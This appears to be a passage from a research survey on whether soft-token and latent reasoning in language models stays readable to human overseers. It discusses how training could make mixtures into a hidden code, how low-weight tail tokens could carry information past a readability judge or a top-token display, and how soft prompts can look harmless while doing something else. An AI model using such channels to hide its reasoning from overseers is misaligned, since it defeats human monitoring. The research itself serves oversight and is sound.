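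| Llama 3.2 3B | One attempt | 25.79 | 32.60 | 32.83 |
| | Pass@32 | 56.26 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | One attempt | 73.62 | 73.69 | 73.74 |
| | Pass@32 | 88.07 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

GRPO and SofT-GRPO are practically tied on single attempts. SofT-GRPO's gains at pass@32 look larger, but they depend on very few questions. For the 1.5B model, three AIME problems and one problem from another competition, AMC 2023, account for about nine tenths of the gain over GRPO. A test with 1,024 attempts per problem supports an advantage for SofT-GRPO on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. However, the GRPO-trained 3B model reached a pass@32 of 57.28% when run with soft tokens, slightly more than SofT-GRPO. Zheng and colleagues don't report how their soft-trained models perform with ordinary tokens, which would have shown whether those models had come to depend on the mixtures.

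The researchers print some of the mixtures after training. The main tokens still form readable sentences, such as one that opens with "Okay, so I need to". But at one position in a GSM8K solution by the 1.5B model, the two largest weights are on "No" and "Yeah". The researchers didn't find this blend in the untrained model's solutions to all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, so they think it emerged in training.

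Training may have produced this blend, but Zheng and colleagues picked out this single example after seeing the output. In their main experiments, the trained and untrained models also ran at different temperatures and with different truncation, which affects the blends that can appear. An overseer can easily read both words, but it is unclear whether the blend expresses hesitation, as the words suggest, or does something else, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing it.

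### Merging a few sampled tokens

*Multiplex Thinking* gets its randomness from ordinary sampling. At each step, it draws K tokens independently from the next-token distribution and combines their embeddings into one vector. If all K draws are the same token, the vector represents only that token. With K = 3 and draws of "tea", "tea" and "coffee", a simple average gives "tea" two thirds of the weight and "coffee" one third. The log-probability of a whole chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the draws, so standard reinforcement learning works without added noise.

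With simple averaging, a list of K tokens completely describes the message at each position, which limits how much information the message can hold. Qwen3.5 4B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so a list of three, where order doesn't matter, can carry at most about 51 bits, compared with 18 for one token. The mixture has no tail of other tokens, so an overseer who sees the list sees everything the model received. The model also can't choose the list freely, because it controls only the probabilities from which the tokens are drawn.

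The default version weights the sampled tokens by their probabilities, which adds at most two numbers to each mixture when K is three. These weights made almost no difference to accuracy, even though the models could have learned to use them during training. In separate training runs with the 7B DeepSeek model, weighted mixtures averaged 41.6% on six maths tests and simple averages 41.3%. For the 1.5B model, the scores were 31.4% and 31.5%.

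The 7B results also show how much of the benefit came from training. These are averages over the six tests, in per cent:

| | Ordinary tokens | Multiplex tokens, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.8 | 40.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.7 | 41.6 |

The advantage of multiplex tokens fell from 4.7 points before training to 3.8 after it. If training had taught the model to use mixtures better, the advantage should have grown.

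The advantage may also come more from length than from the content of the mixtures. All these runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and multiplex chains tend to be shorter. Allowing the untrained model 5,120 ordinary tokens raised its average from 35.8% to 39.6%, most of the way to 40.5%. When Zheng and colleagues allowed the same untrained model 32,768 tokens, it used about 13,000 per problem and scored 55.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.7% here. At that limit, their soft tokens did no better than ordinary ones on single attempts.

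Training on multiplex tokens helped the model find rare solutions. With up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the 7B model solved about 55%, compared with about 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

A printed chain from a trained model is awkward but understandable. Most positions have one token, and the others have alternatives that fit the same sentence, such as "approach" and "arrive". This is some evidence that training doesn't quickly turn the words into a code, particularly since the researchers used no KL penalty. But it is only one chain, and the model may not use the tokens in their ordinary sense even when they are readable. Training could in principle give the combination of "approach" and "arrive" a special meaning.

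### Staying within the vocabulary

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, train models to compress written reasoning into a shorter chain of soft tokens. Their method, Latent-SFT, trains by imitation instead of rewards. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the language model, reads the written reasoning up to the end of each short segment. Latent-SFT converts the encoder's hidden state at that point into a distribution over the vocabulary, and then into a soft token. Training adjusts the encoder and the model until the model can predict the remaining reasoning and the answer from the question and the soft tokens so far. The model then learns to produce the same distributions by itself.

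They define a latent token as any vector in the span of the token embeddings:

z = Σ αᵢEᵢ

This definition is a very weak restriction because the coefficients αᵢ can be any numbers, including negative ones. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has coordinates, so the embeddings normally span the whole space, and even a vector of random noise meets the definition. Large enough coefficients can reach every point as long as the embeddings vary at least slightly in every direction, even though, as Deng and colleagues point out, most of the variation lies in relatively few directions.

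Arbitrary coefficients are also hard for a reader to interpret. The toy soft token (0.7, 0.4) equals 0.7 × "tea" + 0.4 × "coffee", but it also equals 100 × "soup" − 99.3 × "tea" − 99.6 × "coffee". The second formula makes "soup" the top token, although nearly all of its contribution cancels out, and it is hard to say what a coefficient of −99.6 for "coffee" means. In a convex mixture, the weights are never negative and add up to one, so no token's contribution is cancelled by a negative weight, and each weight is a share of the total.

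In practice, Latent-SFT uses convex mixtures because it computes the coefficients with softmax, so an overseer could print the weights. Restricting it to these mixtures improved the results. The table compares Latent-SFT with a version that uses the hidden states directly and with ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning. The first row averages scores over four sets of simpler maths problems, and all scores are in per cent.

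| Model and test | Written reasoning | Hidden states | Vocabulary mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, simpler problems | 53.8 | 47.7 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH500 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 79.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7 | 7.8 | 19.2 |

The mixtures also shortened the reasoning from 56.5 positions to 10.3 for the 1B model, and from 2,766 to 759 for the 7B model on MATH500. The 7B comparison has the same weakness as the multiplex one, since Deng and colleagues limited all chains to about 4,000 tokens and the written chains on AIME 2024 averaged 4,016. The comparison between mixtures and hidden states is more informative because both kinds of chain were well below the limit. In these models at least, the mixtures, which a person can partly read, were also more effective than the hidden states.

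Deng and colleagues counted how many tokens from each segment of the written reasoning appeared among the top K tokens of the corresponding mixture. For almost all questions, the average was above one token per mixture. The training did not require this, because any distribution that let the model predict the rest would have worked. The result suggests that ordinary words stay prominent in the mixture weights even when the training would permit a code.

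But the check used values of K as high as 300, far more tokens than a person would read at each position. Much of the written reasoning in the test consists of short calculations such as 20 × 0.45 = 9, and a list of 300 tokens with many numbers could match some of these by chance. Repeating the count with the reasoning for a different question would show how often that happens.

### Models that depend on their latent tokens

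The clearest evidence that training can make such messages indispensable comes from Coconut, in which the model feeds its final hidden state, rather than a soft token, directly back as its next input. Training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with these hidden states. *The Illusion of Superposition?* tests Coconut on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with invented words. A puzzle might state that every dax is a wug, that every wug is a blicket and that Rex is a dax, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple.

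The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models, and also trained small networks from scratch on a simplified version with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. They then removed the latent tokens and measured accuracy again.

| Model | With latent tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-360M, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 100.0 |
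| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The fine-tuned models lost at most 1.0 point. The logit lens ranked the final answer highest in GPT-2's latent tokens from the first step, while a model that wrote out its reasoning named the intermediate words before the answer. The fine-tuned model seems to take a shortcut by working out the answer while reading the question, then copying it from one latent token to the next. An overseer who saw "blicket" in every latent token would have read the content correctly but would have been wrong to think that the model needed it.

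The models trained from scratch needed their latent tokens. At intermediate steps, these tokens gave most weight to the correct next symbol and some to other symbols that the current one leads to, as expected of a model that keeps several paths open. The same pattern appeared in a network first trained on written reasoning, so previous training on ordinary tokens doesn't always prevent it.

The size of the drop from 94.5% to 13.8% is uncertain. In three training runs of a two-layer network of the same width, average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 30.9%. Part of the drop may also come from how these models were trained, which was to name the first symbol on the path after one latent token, the second after two, and so on. Without latent tokens, a model might name an early step instead of the final answer, which would explain how it could score far below 50% on a question with two options. In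 that case, the model depends on the number of latent tokens as well as their content. Replacing them with latent tokens from another puzzle would separate the two effects.

Dependence on the latent tokens also varied with the shape of the network. Among networks of about 15 million parameters, a narrow 12-layer one scored 72.4% with latent tokens and 70.0% without them, so it hardly used them.

These small networks show that training can produce a channel that a model relies on. They are weak evidence about whether a language model would give new meanings to words, because the networks never learned a human language. Coconut's vectors also don't have to pass through vocabulary weights. The researchers did not run their tests on models trained with soft tokens by reinforcement learning, and list this as a limitation.

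### Measuring and rewarding readability

None of these studies measured readability before and after training. The search for the "No" and "Yeah" blend comes closest, but it looked for only one pattern in the untrained model's output and didn't test how readable the rest was. Deng and colleagues counted written tokens only in trained models.

A direct test would give a reader, either a person or another language model, only the top tokens from copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The reader would try to predict the model's next steps or final answer. If the predictions got worse while the model's own accuracy held up, the top tokens would account for less of what the messages do. Replacing the tails, the lower-probability tokens, at each stage would then show whether they held the missing information. All copies should run at the same temperature and with the same truncation,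 because either setting can change how readable a mixture looks.

Developers could also try to train for readability. With ordinary text, they can have another language model judge whether the reasoning is coherent and include that judgment in the reward. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (Jain and Rappazzo, 2025) describes this as difficult with mixtures. The paper used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B with a method similar to Multiplex Thinking, and the rewards didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The method brought gains of 5 to 35% on seven of ten reasoning tasks.

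One suggested workaround is to draw one token from each mixture and reward the resulting text. The reward would then mainly affect the tokens that the judge is likely to see. Unlikely tokens that together hold 3% of a mixture's weight would be drawn about three times in a hundred, so a code in those tokens could survive with little effect on the judge's score.

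## Reading a mixture back into words

If the program saves a soft token's mixture weights, an overseer can print the top token, or the top k tokens with their weights. If it saves only the vector, the overseer has to work backwards from it, usually by looking for the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

### Printing the top tokens

The simplest way to display a mixture is to print only its top token. Zhang and colleagues do this for a model multiplying 43 × 34, and the result is normal English, which they call highly readable. The model splits the numbers by place value, gets 172 for 43 × 4 and 1,290 for 43 × 30, and adds them to get 1,462. This takes 96 tokens, while an ordinary chain of thought takes 157 to reach the same answer.

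The trace leaves out the weights, so the printed sentences look equally certain throughout. A second figure shows the three largest weights at each step of the multiplication. These are fairly even where the model could continue in several ways, but during the arithmetic almost all the weight is on one token. Neither figure shows the tokens below the top three.

Fluent text is also weaker evidence of readability than it seems. A model not trained on mixtures mostly continues from each one's top token, so the top tokens would form sentences whether or not the other weights had any effect.

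An overseer might not notice that the model was reading mixtures. The code in Zhang and colleagues' paper stores the top token's ID as the next token at each step. Converting those IDs to text would give something like the 96-token trace, with no sign of the other tokens' weights.

Printing more of a mixture's tokens doesn't always make it easier to interpret. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a model that revises a whole block of text in several passes. After each pass, the researchers took the eight most probable tokens at each position and checked whether they matched the final text there or nearby. Many matched nothing, particularly in later passes, when the model was almost certain of one token and the other seven were arbitrary. The researchers call these tokens noise, but a token that looks arbitrary to a person could still affect the model that receives it.

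Displaying a fixed number of tokens, k, has the same fault as truncating to k, because it adds clutter at confident steps and omits real candidates at uncertain ones. The display could instead show every token above some weight, such as 1%, followed by the total weight of the rest, so that the overseer at least knows how much of the mixture is missing.

### Searching for the nearest token

When only the vector is available, the token a program recovers can depend on how it measures closeness. The toy soft token from the first section is (0.7, 0.4), made of 0.6 "tea" at (1, 0), 0.3 "coffee" at (0, 1) and 0.1 "soup" at (1, 1). By ordinary distance, "tea" is nearest at 0.5, and "soup" is 0.67 away. The dot product, which favours long vectors, ranks "soup" first with 1.1 against 0.7 for "tea". Cosine similarity also ranks "soup" first, with 0.96 against 0.87. Two of the three standard measures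 return the token with the smallest weight because "soup" points between the other two.

The search can also return a token that isn't in the mixture. Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, averaged the word vectors of 90 fruits from a Wikipedia list. The nearest word to the average was "fruit", which summarizes the mixture well but is a poor guide to the words in it.

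### Why the vector may not determine the weights

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (−1, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1). Then

½A + ½B = (0, 0) = ½C + ½D

The two mixtures have no token in common but produce the same vector. Nearest-token search doesn't help, since all four tokens are at a distance of 1 from that vector. Such overlaps are unavoidable in a large vocabulary, because whenever a table has at least two more tokens than dimensions, some mixture of one group of tokens equals a mixture of a separate group.

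Carathéodory's theorem states that any point in the convex hull of a set of points in d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 of them. Qwen3.5 4B has 2,560-dimensional embeddings, so a soft token that mixes all 248,320 entries of its vocabulary equals some mixture of at most 2,561 of them. There may be many such mixtures, and the theorem doesn't show which tokens the sender favoured.

The ambiguity shrinks when one token dominates. For example, 0.99 A + 0.01 B gives (0.98, 0). A is the only token with a positive first coordinate, so any mixture that produces this vector has a weight of at least 0.98 on A. An overseer could therefore read the vector as "A", but could not tell how the remaining 2% of the weight is divided among the tokens.

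The receiver also gets (0, 0) in both cases, so this vector can't make it respond differently to "A or B" than to "C or D". A saved list of weights shows how the sender made the message, but some differences between lists may never reach the receiver.

Knowing how the sender computes its weights can sometimes remove the ambiguity. Smaller models typically use the same table for input embeddings and unembedding. With a hidden state (h₁, h₂), such a model would give A, B, C and D the logits h₁, −h₁, h₂ and −h₂. It could never produce ½A + ½B, because C and D can't both have very low logits. The only distribution it could produce with a soft token at (0, 0) gives each token a weight of ¼.

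The same holds for any model with a shared table, as long as the program doesn't truncate the distribution. Suppose the hidden states h and h′ lead to the distributions p and p′ and the soft tokens e and e′, all at temperature T. Substituting the softmax formula gives

Σ (pᵢ − p′ᵢ)(log pᵢ − log p′ᵢ) = (e − e′) · (h − h′) / T

If the soft tokens are equal, the right side is zero. Every term on the left is zero or positive, because the larger probability also has the larger logarithm. Each term must then be zero, so p and p′ are equal. In exact arithmetic, each soft token comes from only one distribution that the model can produce.

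This argument doesn't cover most of the systems described so far. They truncate the distribution, add noise to the weights, or average in the embeddings of another model, and larger models usually have separate tables. Rounding can also hide small weights even where the argument applies.

### Recovering a short mixture

Truncation makes recovery easier in another way, because it leaves only a few tokens to find. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, set out when a short list of non-negative weights is the only one that fits a set of linear equations. For a soft token, the equations are its d coordinates and the requirement that the weights add up to one. Every mixture of at most k tokens has a unique solution if and only if the embedding table meets this condition:

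- every token is a corner of the convex hull, and every set of k tokens forms a face of it.

A set of tokens forms a face if, in some direction, their embeddings are all equally far out and every other token's embedding is less far out. A mixture that is just as far out in that direction can contain only tokens from the set. Suppose each token is given a coefficient, not all zero, so that the coefficients sum to zero and the embeddings weighted by them also sum to zero. Every set of k tokens forms a face exactly when every such choice of coefficients has at least k + 1 positive and k + 1 negative ones.

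The tokens A, B, C and D are the corners of a square. A and C share an edge, so ½A + ½C has only one reading. A and B are at opposite corners, so ½A + ½B is the centre of the square and can also be read as ½C + ½D. Since A + B − C − D = 0, the cancelling list is 1, 1, −1, −1. It has two coefficients of each sign, so the guarantee covers only single tokens.

Wang, Xu and Tang also prove that guaranteed recovery of every mixture of k tokens requires at least 2k + 1 equations. A soft token supplies d + 1, so k can't exceed d/2, or 1,280 tokens for Qwen3.5 4B. This is an upper limit for the best possible table, and a real table could fail with far fewer tokens.

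An overseer who knows that a message has at most ten tokens needs a weaker guarantee, that no two such mixtures have the same vector. For two different mixtures to match, a weighted sum of 20 or fewer embeddings would have to equal exactly zero. This is unlikely by chance in 2,560 dimensions, unless the table contains duplicates. The vector should then determine the list in principle, but there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sets of ten tokens, far too many to try one by one.

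A common shortcut in such problems is to look for the non-negative solution with the smallest total weight. Donoho and Tanner found the exact geometric condition under which this always works, according to *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least $\ell_1$-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013). But this shortcut can't distinguish between candidate mixtures, because the weights of every mixture add up to one.

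Summers-Stay and colleagues tried other methods on 100,000 word vectors with 300 dimensions. They averaged the vectors of several words and counted how many of the words each method could recover. Nearest-neighbour search recovered 2. LASSO, a standard method that balances accuracy against the size of the weights, recovered 5. They then ran LASSO over a wide range of settings, collected the words it selected and solved for the exact weights, which recovered 36.

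Related words were easier to recover. In a larger table, about 20 randomly chosen words could be recovered, compared with more than 90 from the same neighbourhood. That is encouraging for soft tokens, since the candidates at a given step are often similar. But soft tokens usually have very uneven weights, and a token with a weight of 0.001 would be easier to lose than one word in an average of 36.

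These were static word vectors, which a separate program had computed from text statistics. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) also compares recovery methods using vectors of this kind. The input table of a large language model may behave differently. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (2019) notes that trained word embeddings fail one standard condition for reliable recovery, because many of them point in similar directions. Recovery may still succeed when this condition fails, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

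The closest test on language models covers only single tokens. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for tokens that can never be the most probable because their rows of the unembedding matrix lie inside the hull of the other rows. They found such tokens in 13 of 143 translation models and none of seven language models. This suggests that a language model's token rows are usually corners of the hull, as the condition above requires, but it doesn't show whether pairs or larger sets form faces.

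No one seems to have tested recovering mixtures from a large language model's input table. The experiment would be simple, since a program could make soft tokens from known weights, hide those weights from the overseer, and compare them with the weights the overseer recovers.

### A warning from soft prompts

Even when a vector matches a token perfectly, we may learn little from the match about what the vector does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Prompt Waywardness* with soft prompts, which are vectors that a program places before a model's input and trains until the model does a task well, without changing the model itself.

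Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while keeping them close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. They minimized

task loss + γ‖P − T‖² / n

Here P is the soft prompt, T is the sequence of embeddings of the chosen text, n is the text's length in tokens, and γ controls how closely P must match T. They used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and 62 texts, 32 of them instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. To read a trained prompt, they replaced each vector with the token whose embedding had the largest dot product with it.

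The table shows average accuracy with and without the matching requirement, and how well the words read from the matched prompts agreed with the chosen text. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Accuracy, unrestricted prompt | Accuracy, matched prompt | Word overlap with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two ratings | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
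| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Question types | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Prompts that matched a correct description of their task did no better than those that matched irrelevant text, with average accuracy losses of 1.6% and 1.5% respectively, relative to unrestricted prompts. The loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest on the two-rating film reviews. Very short prompts were harder to match to a chosen text, with an overlap below 60% for four-token texts.

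Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token and that a deep network can turn small differences in its input into very different outputs. They warn that a developer could show customers harmless text while the actual prompt discriminated against a minority.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to soft tokens. Khashabi and colleagues argue that searching over word probabilities is analogous to searching over embeddings, because each distribution corresponds to a weighted combination of embeddings that span the space. But the embeddings span the space only if the weights are unrestricted. Mixture weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so a mixture always lies within the convex hull of the embeddings. In the square above, for example, a mixture starting from A can move left towards the other tokens but not right.

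A mixture inside the hull can still differ from its nearest token. If a mixture is 90% "tea", its nearest token by distance would usually be "tea", and the program could divide the other 10% among hundreds of thousands of tokens. It is an open question whether that 10% is enough to make a model do an unrelated task. One could test this by repeating the experiment, but training mixture weights instead of free vectors, with a minimum weight on each token of the chosen text.

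The vectors also come from different processes. Khashabi and colleagues searched for prompts that did one thing but looked like another. In CIPHER or Soft Thinking, the weights come from next-token predictions, and nothing in that process favours a misleading text. *Prompt Waywardness* therefore shows what an optimizer can produce, but not how often ordinary soft tokens mislead. It is more relevant to messages shaped by reinforcement learning or sent by a model trained to deceive the overseer.

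Later work on soft prompts has mostly confirmed the warning. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites evidence that soft prompts and natural language occupy different regions of the embedding space, which is another reason to be cautious about applying these results to mixtures.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) proposes checking a reading by replacing the soft prompt with the tokens that an overseer would print and measuring how much the model's output changes. The reading counts as faithful if the output stays the same. The paper also argues that soft prompts will be readable only if training explicitly rewards readability.

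Rizvi-Martel and colleagues in effect ran a limited version of this check when they swapped a single soft token for its top token once every 50 steps. The hidden states hardly changed, and *The Illusion of Superposition?* reports that the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions stayed at or below about 0.1 across steps and layers. So the top token was a fairly faithful reading of a typical soft token in those untrained models. But the experiment never replaced a whole chain, and someone would have to repeat the check at steps where the model is uncertain and after training.

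Another approach is to have a model describe the vectors. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) take the internal activations that a soft prompt produces, insert them into a second prompt, and have a model describe the task. This method interprets the whole soft prompt together instead of one vector at a time. The descriptions were often accurate, and became more faithful as the soft prompts got better at their tasks. But the overseer then has to trust a generated description, which can be wrong.

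### Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

Coconut's latent tokens are hidden states, so they have no mixture weights to print. The usual substitute is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, which lists the highest-scoring tokens. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested how much of a model's reasoning this projection recovers. They studied Coconut and a similar method called CODI, each with GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, on grade-school maths problems.

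Dilgren and Wiegreffe also checked whether the models needed their latent tokens. Replacing each token with the average for its position lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points on the maths problems. It made almost no difference on two sets of logic puzzles, so they read only the latent tokens from the maths problems.

In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens in the GPT-2 Coconut model include 30, 40 and 70, the results of the three steps. The numbers being multiplied rank lower. At one position, the top token is a marker that introduces an answer, followed by 3 and 10. At another, the same marker ranks above 5 and 8. Printing only the top token at each position would show an overseer the results but not the numbers that were multiplied.

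To test this on a larger scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that starts from the final answer and looks for each number in a known solution among the top ten tokens at earlier positions. It found a complete solution for 65% of the problems that the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly. The figure rose to 93% when the program could also take numbers from the question. The other three models reached 65 to 71% with numbers from the question but only 8 to 17% without them, so their latent tokens mostly contained intermediate results.

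As a control, they searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found even the best of five such solutions for only 2 to 8% of problems. Deng and colleagues' count of written tokens in Latent-SFT had no such control. But the search control may be too easy to pass, because the search starts with the final answer, and a solution to another problem usually ends in a different number. A stricter control would keep the right answer and change the intermediate results.

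Longer solutions were harder to find. When the program used numbers from the question, its success rate on the GPT-2 Coconut model fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step problems. Two-step problems are an easy test because the program often has to find only one intermediate result.

An overseer normally doesn't have the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a method that treats the top number at each position as the result of a calculation and looks for numbers that could have produced it. They checked each proposed step by changing a number in the question and seeing whether the result in the latent token changed as expected. In 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers, every step passed at least one of three checks, and in 67% every step passed all three. The rates were much lower for wrong answers.

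These checks show that the numbers in the latent tokens depend on the question in the expected way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this doesn't show that the model uses those numbers later. They also point out that training on written solutions may have made these models unusually readable.

Vocabulary projection can find only concepts that have their own token. The program had to count "5" as a match for 0.5, and one model apparently represented 30% as "30". In another problem, the intermediate result 21 was missing from the list, but "210" and "2100" were on it. These could be traces of 21 or unrelated numbers. The second method used only problems whose numbers were all single tokens.

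Soft tokens have a similar problem with words that take several tokens. Suppose one mixture is half "Ann" and half "Mari", and the next is half "a" and half "e". An overseer can read all four pieces but can't tell whether the sender was choosing between Anna and Marie or between Anne and Maria, because the weights at each position don't show which pieces belong together.

The share of the probability covered by the top ten tokens also varies widely between models. For three of the four models, the top ten covered at least 90% of the probability in the median problem. For the Llama CODI model, it took the top 5,000 to reach the same share.

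### Which messages come with words attached

A message has a vocabulary basis by construction if the program builds it from weights on tokens. Plain soft tokens meet this definition. *Stream of Belief* (2026) calls them belief tokens and notes that they always lie in the convex hull of the embeddings. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trains a model to compress segments of written reasoning into mixtures of a limited number of real token embeddings. The researchers say this keeps the messages anchored to the meanings of words. The construction guarantees that a list of words exists, but the model could still learn to use the weights in ways that don't match the words' meanings.

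In some formats, the token weights describe only part of the vector. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) combines a soft token with a hidden state, so an overseer can print the soft token's weights but has to interpret the hidden state. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* adds random noise to the vector, so the printed weights describe only the vector before the noise was added.

The model in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) forms convex mixtures of 12,000 to 24,000 learned categories instead of about 150,000 vocabulary tokens. This saves computation. It also means the message is not tied to the meanings of individual tokens, which is one of the method's aims. An overseer could print the weights, but would have to work out what each category means to understand them.

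| What the overseer has | What can be printed directly | What has to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs and mixture weights | Every token and weight in the message | Nothing about which tokens went in |
| Soft token as a vector | Nothing | The tokens and their weights |
| Mixture weights for a vector with added noise | The weights before the noise | The effect of the noise |
| Mixture weights and a hidden state | The weights of the mixture | The content of the hidden state |
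| Weights on learned categories | Category numbers and weights | The meaning of each category |
| Hidden state or key-value cache | Nothing | All of its content |

A message can have token labels without being a mixture of words. J-Comm's readouts, for example, have token IDs, but they measure directions in a hidden state and may leave out most of that state.

The safest way to send a soft token is to send the list of weights and have the receiver's program build the vector from it. The overseer's copy of the list then includes every weight used to build the vector. If the sender sends a vector and a separate list, the overseer can multiply the list by the embedding table and compare the result with the vector. A mismatch larger than rounding error would show that the list is incomplete or wrong.

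## How much information the weights can carry

Even when an overseer has the full list of weights, a screen usually has room for only a few tokens per position, so two messages that look the same on screen may differ further down the list. The number of different messages that would produce the same display sets an upper limit on how much information the display leaves out. This limit doesn't show what information the hidden weights actually carry or whether the receiving model uses it.

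### Counting lists with the same top token

A token sampled from a vocabulary of about 152,000, the size in the Qwen3 models, carries at most log₂ 152,000 = 17.2 bits. Suppose the sender transmits weights instead. The top token always gets 0.9, the same nine other tokens always share the remaining 0.1, and the program rounds every share to a multiple of 0.001. That leaves 100 steps to divide among nine tokens, any of which may get none. If the steps stand in a row with eight dividers between the tokens' shares, each division corresponds to one choice of 8 places out of 108:

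C(108, 8) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹

This is 38.4 bits, more than two sampled tokens can carry. An overseer who saw only the top token and its weight would see "tea 0.9" every time.

The count depends heavily on what may vary. In all four rows below, the top token stays at 0.9.

| What varies below the top token | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which of nine named tokens gets which of nine fixed, different weights | 18.5 |
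| The shares of nine named tokens, in steps of 0.001 | 38.4 |
| The shares of nine named tokens, in steps of 0.0001 | 64.5 |
| The choice of nine tokens from the vocabulary and their shares, in steps of 0.001 | 173.8 |

The choice of tokens accounts for most of the last figure. An overseer who printed all ten tokens to four decimal places would see all of these differences, so the limits describe what a particular display omits.

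A confident sender can carry as much information as a less confident one. If the top token has a weight of 0.99 and the step size is 0.0001, the remaining 0.01 again gives 100 steps to divide, so the limit is again 38.4 bits. The low entropy measured in Soft Thinking's mixtures means that the tail has little weight, but it doesn't limit the number of ways to divide that weight. Very small weights are, however, harder to store and detect.

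### From the probabilities back to the hidden state

The sender can't set its tens of thousands of probabilities independently, because they all come from one hidden state. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the softmax formula. With natural logarithms and a temperature of 1,

log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token i. Each log-ratio is therefore a linear equation in the coordinates of h, and enough independent equations determine h completely.

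If three tokens have w₁ = (0, 0), w₂ = (1, 0) and w₃ = (0, 1), and the hidden state is h = (1, −2), the logits are 0, 1 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.260, 0.705 and 0.035. Someone who has only the probabilities can compute log(p₂/p₁) = 1, which is the first coordinate of h, and log(p₃/p₁) = −2, which is the second. Computing the second coordinate requires the probability of the least likely token. If the program kept only the top two tokens, the rescaled weights would be 0.731 and 0.269 whether that coordinate was −2, −4 or any other negative number.

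Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove the general result in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. For a model with d-dimensional hidden states, d + 1 log-probabilities are normally enough to recover the hidden state up to a linear transformation, which anyone with the unembedding matrix can undo. For Qwen3.5 4B, that means 2,561 probabilities determine the other 245,759.

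In practice, Nazir and colleagues got better results with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens, probably because some tokens' rows are almost combinations of others. In the example, if w₃ were (1, 0.01), its log-ratio would be h₁ + 0.01h₂, and an error of 0.01 in that log-ratio would become an error of 1 in the second coordinate. Still, the compression lost little that mattered for their purpose, since a program that guesses hidden prompts did about as well with the short vectors as an earlier one did with the full distribution.

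An exact, complete list of token probabilities carries nearly the same information as the final hidden state, and a program can convert either into the other. The hidden state looks like meaningless numbers to a person, while the top of the probability list is easy to read. The full list, however, contains everything in the sender's last layer except what has no effect on the probabilities.

### The softmax bottleneck

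The same equations restrict which distributions a sender can produce. If the example had a fourth token with w₄ = (1, 1), its logit would always be the sum of the second and third logits, so p₄ = p₂p₃/p₁ for every hidden state. The first three probabilities would then determine the fourth, so the sender couldn't choose it separately and it would add no information.

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) called this restriction the softmax bottleneck. They put the logits into a matrix with one row per context and one column per token. The matrix's rank, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, can't exceed d. If the true log-probabilities of a language form a matrix of rank greater than d + 1, no model with one softmax layer of width d can match them in every context. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) states the same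 limit for a model's output probabilities, which lie on a d-dimensional surface within the set of all distributions.

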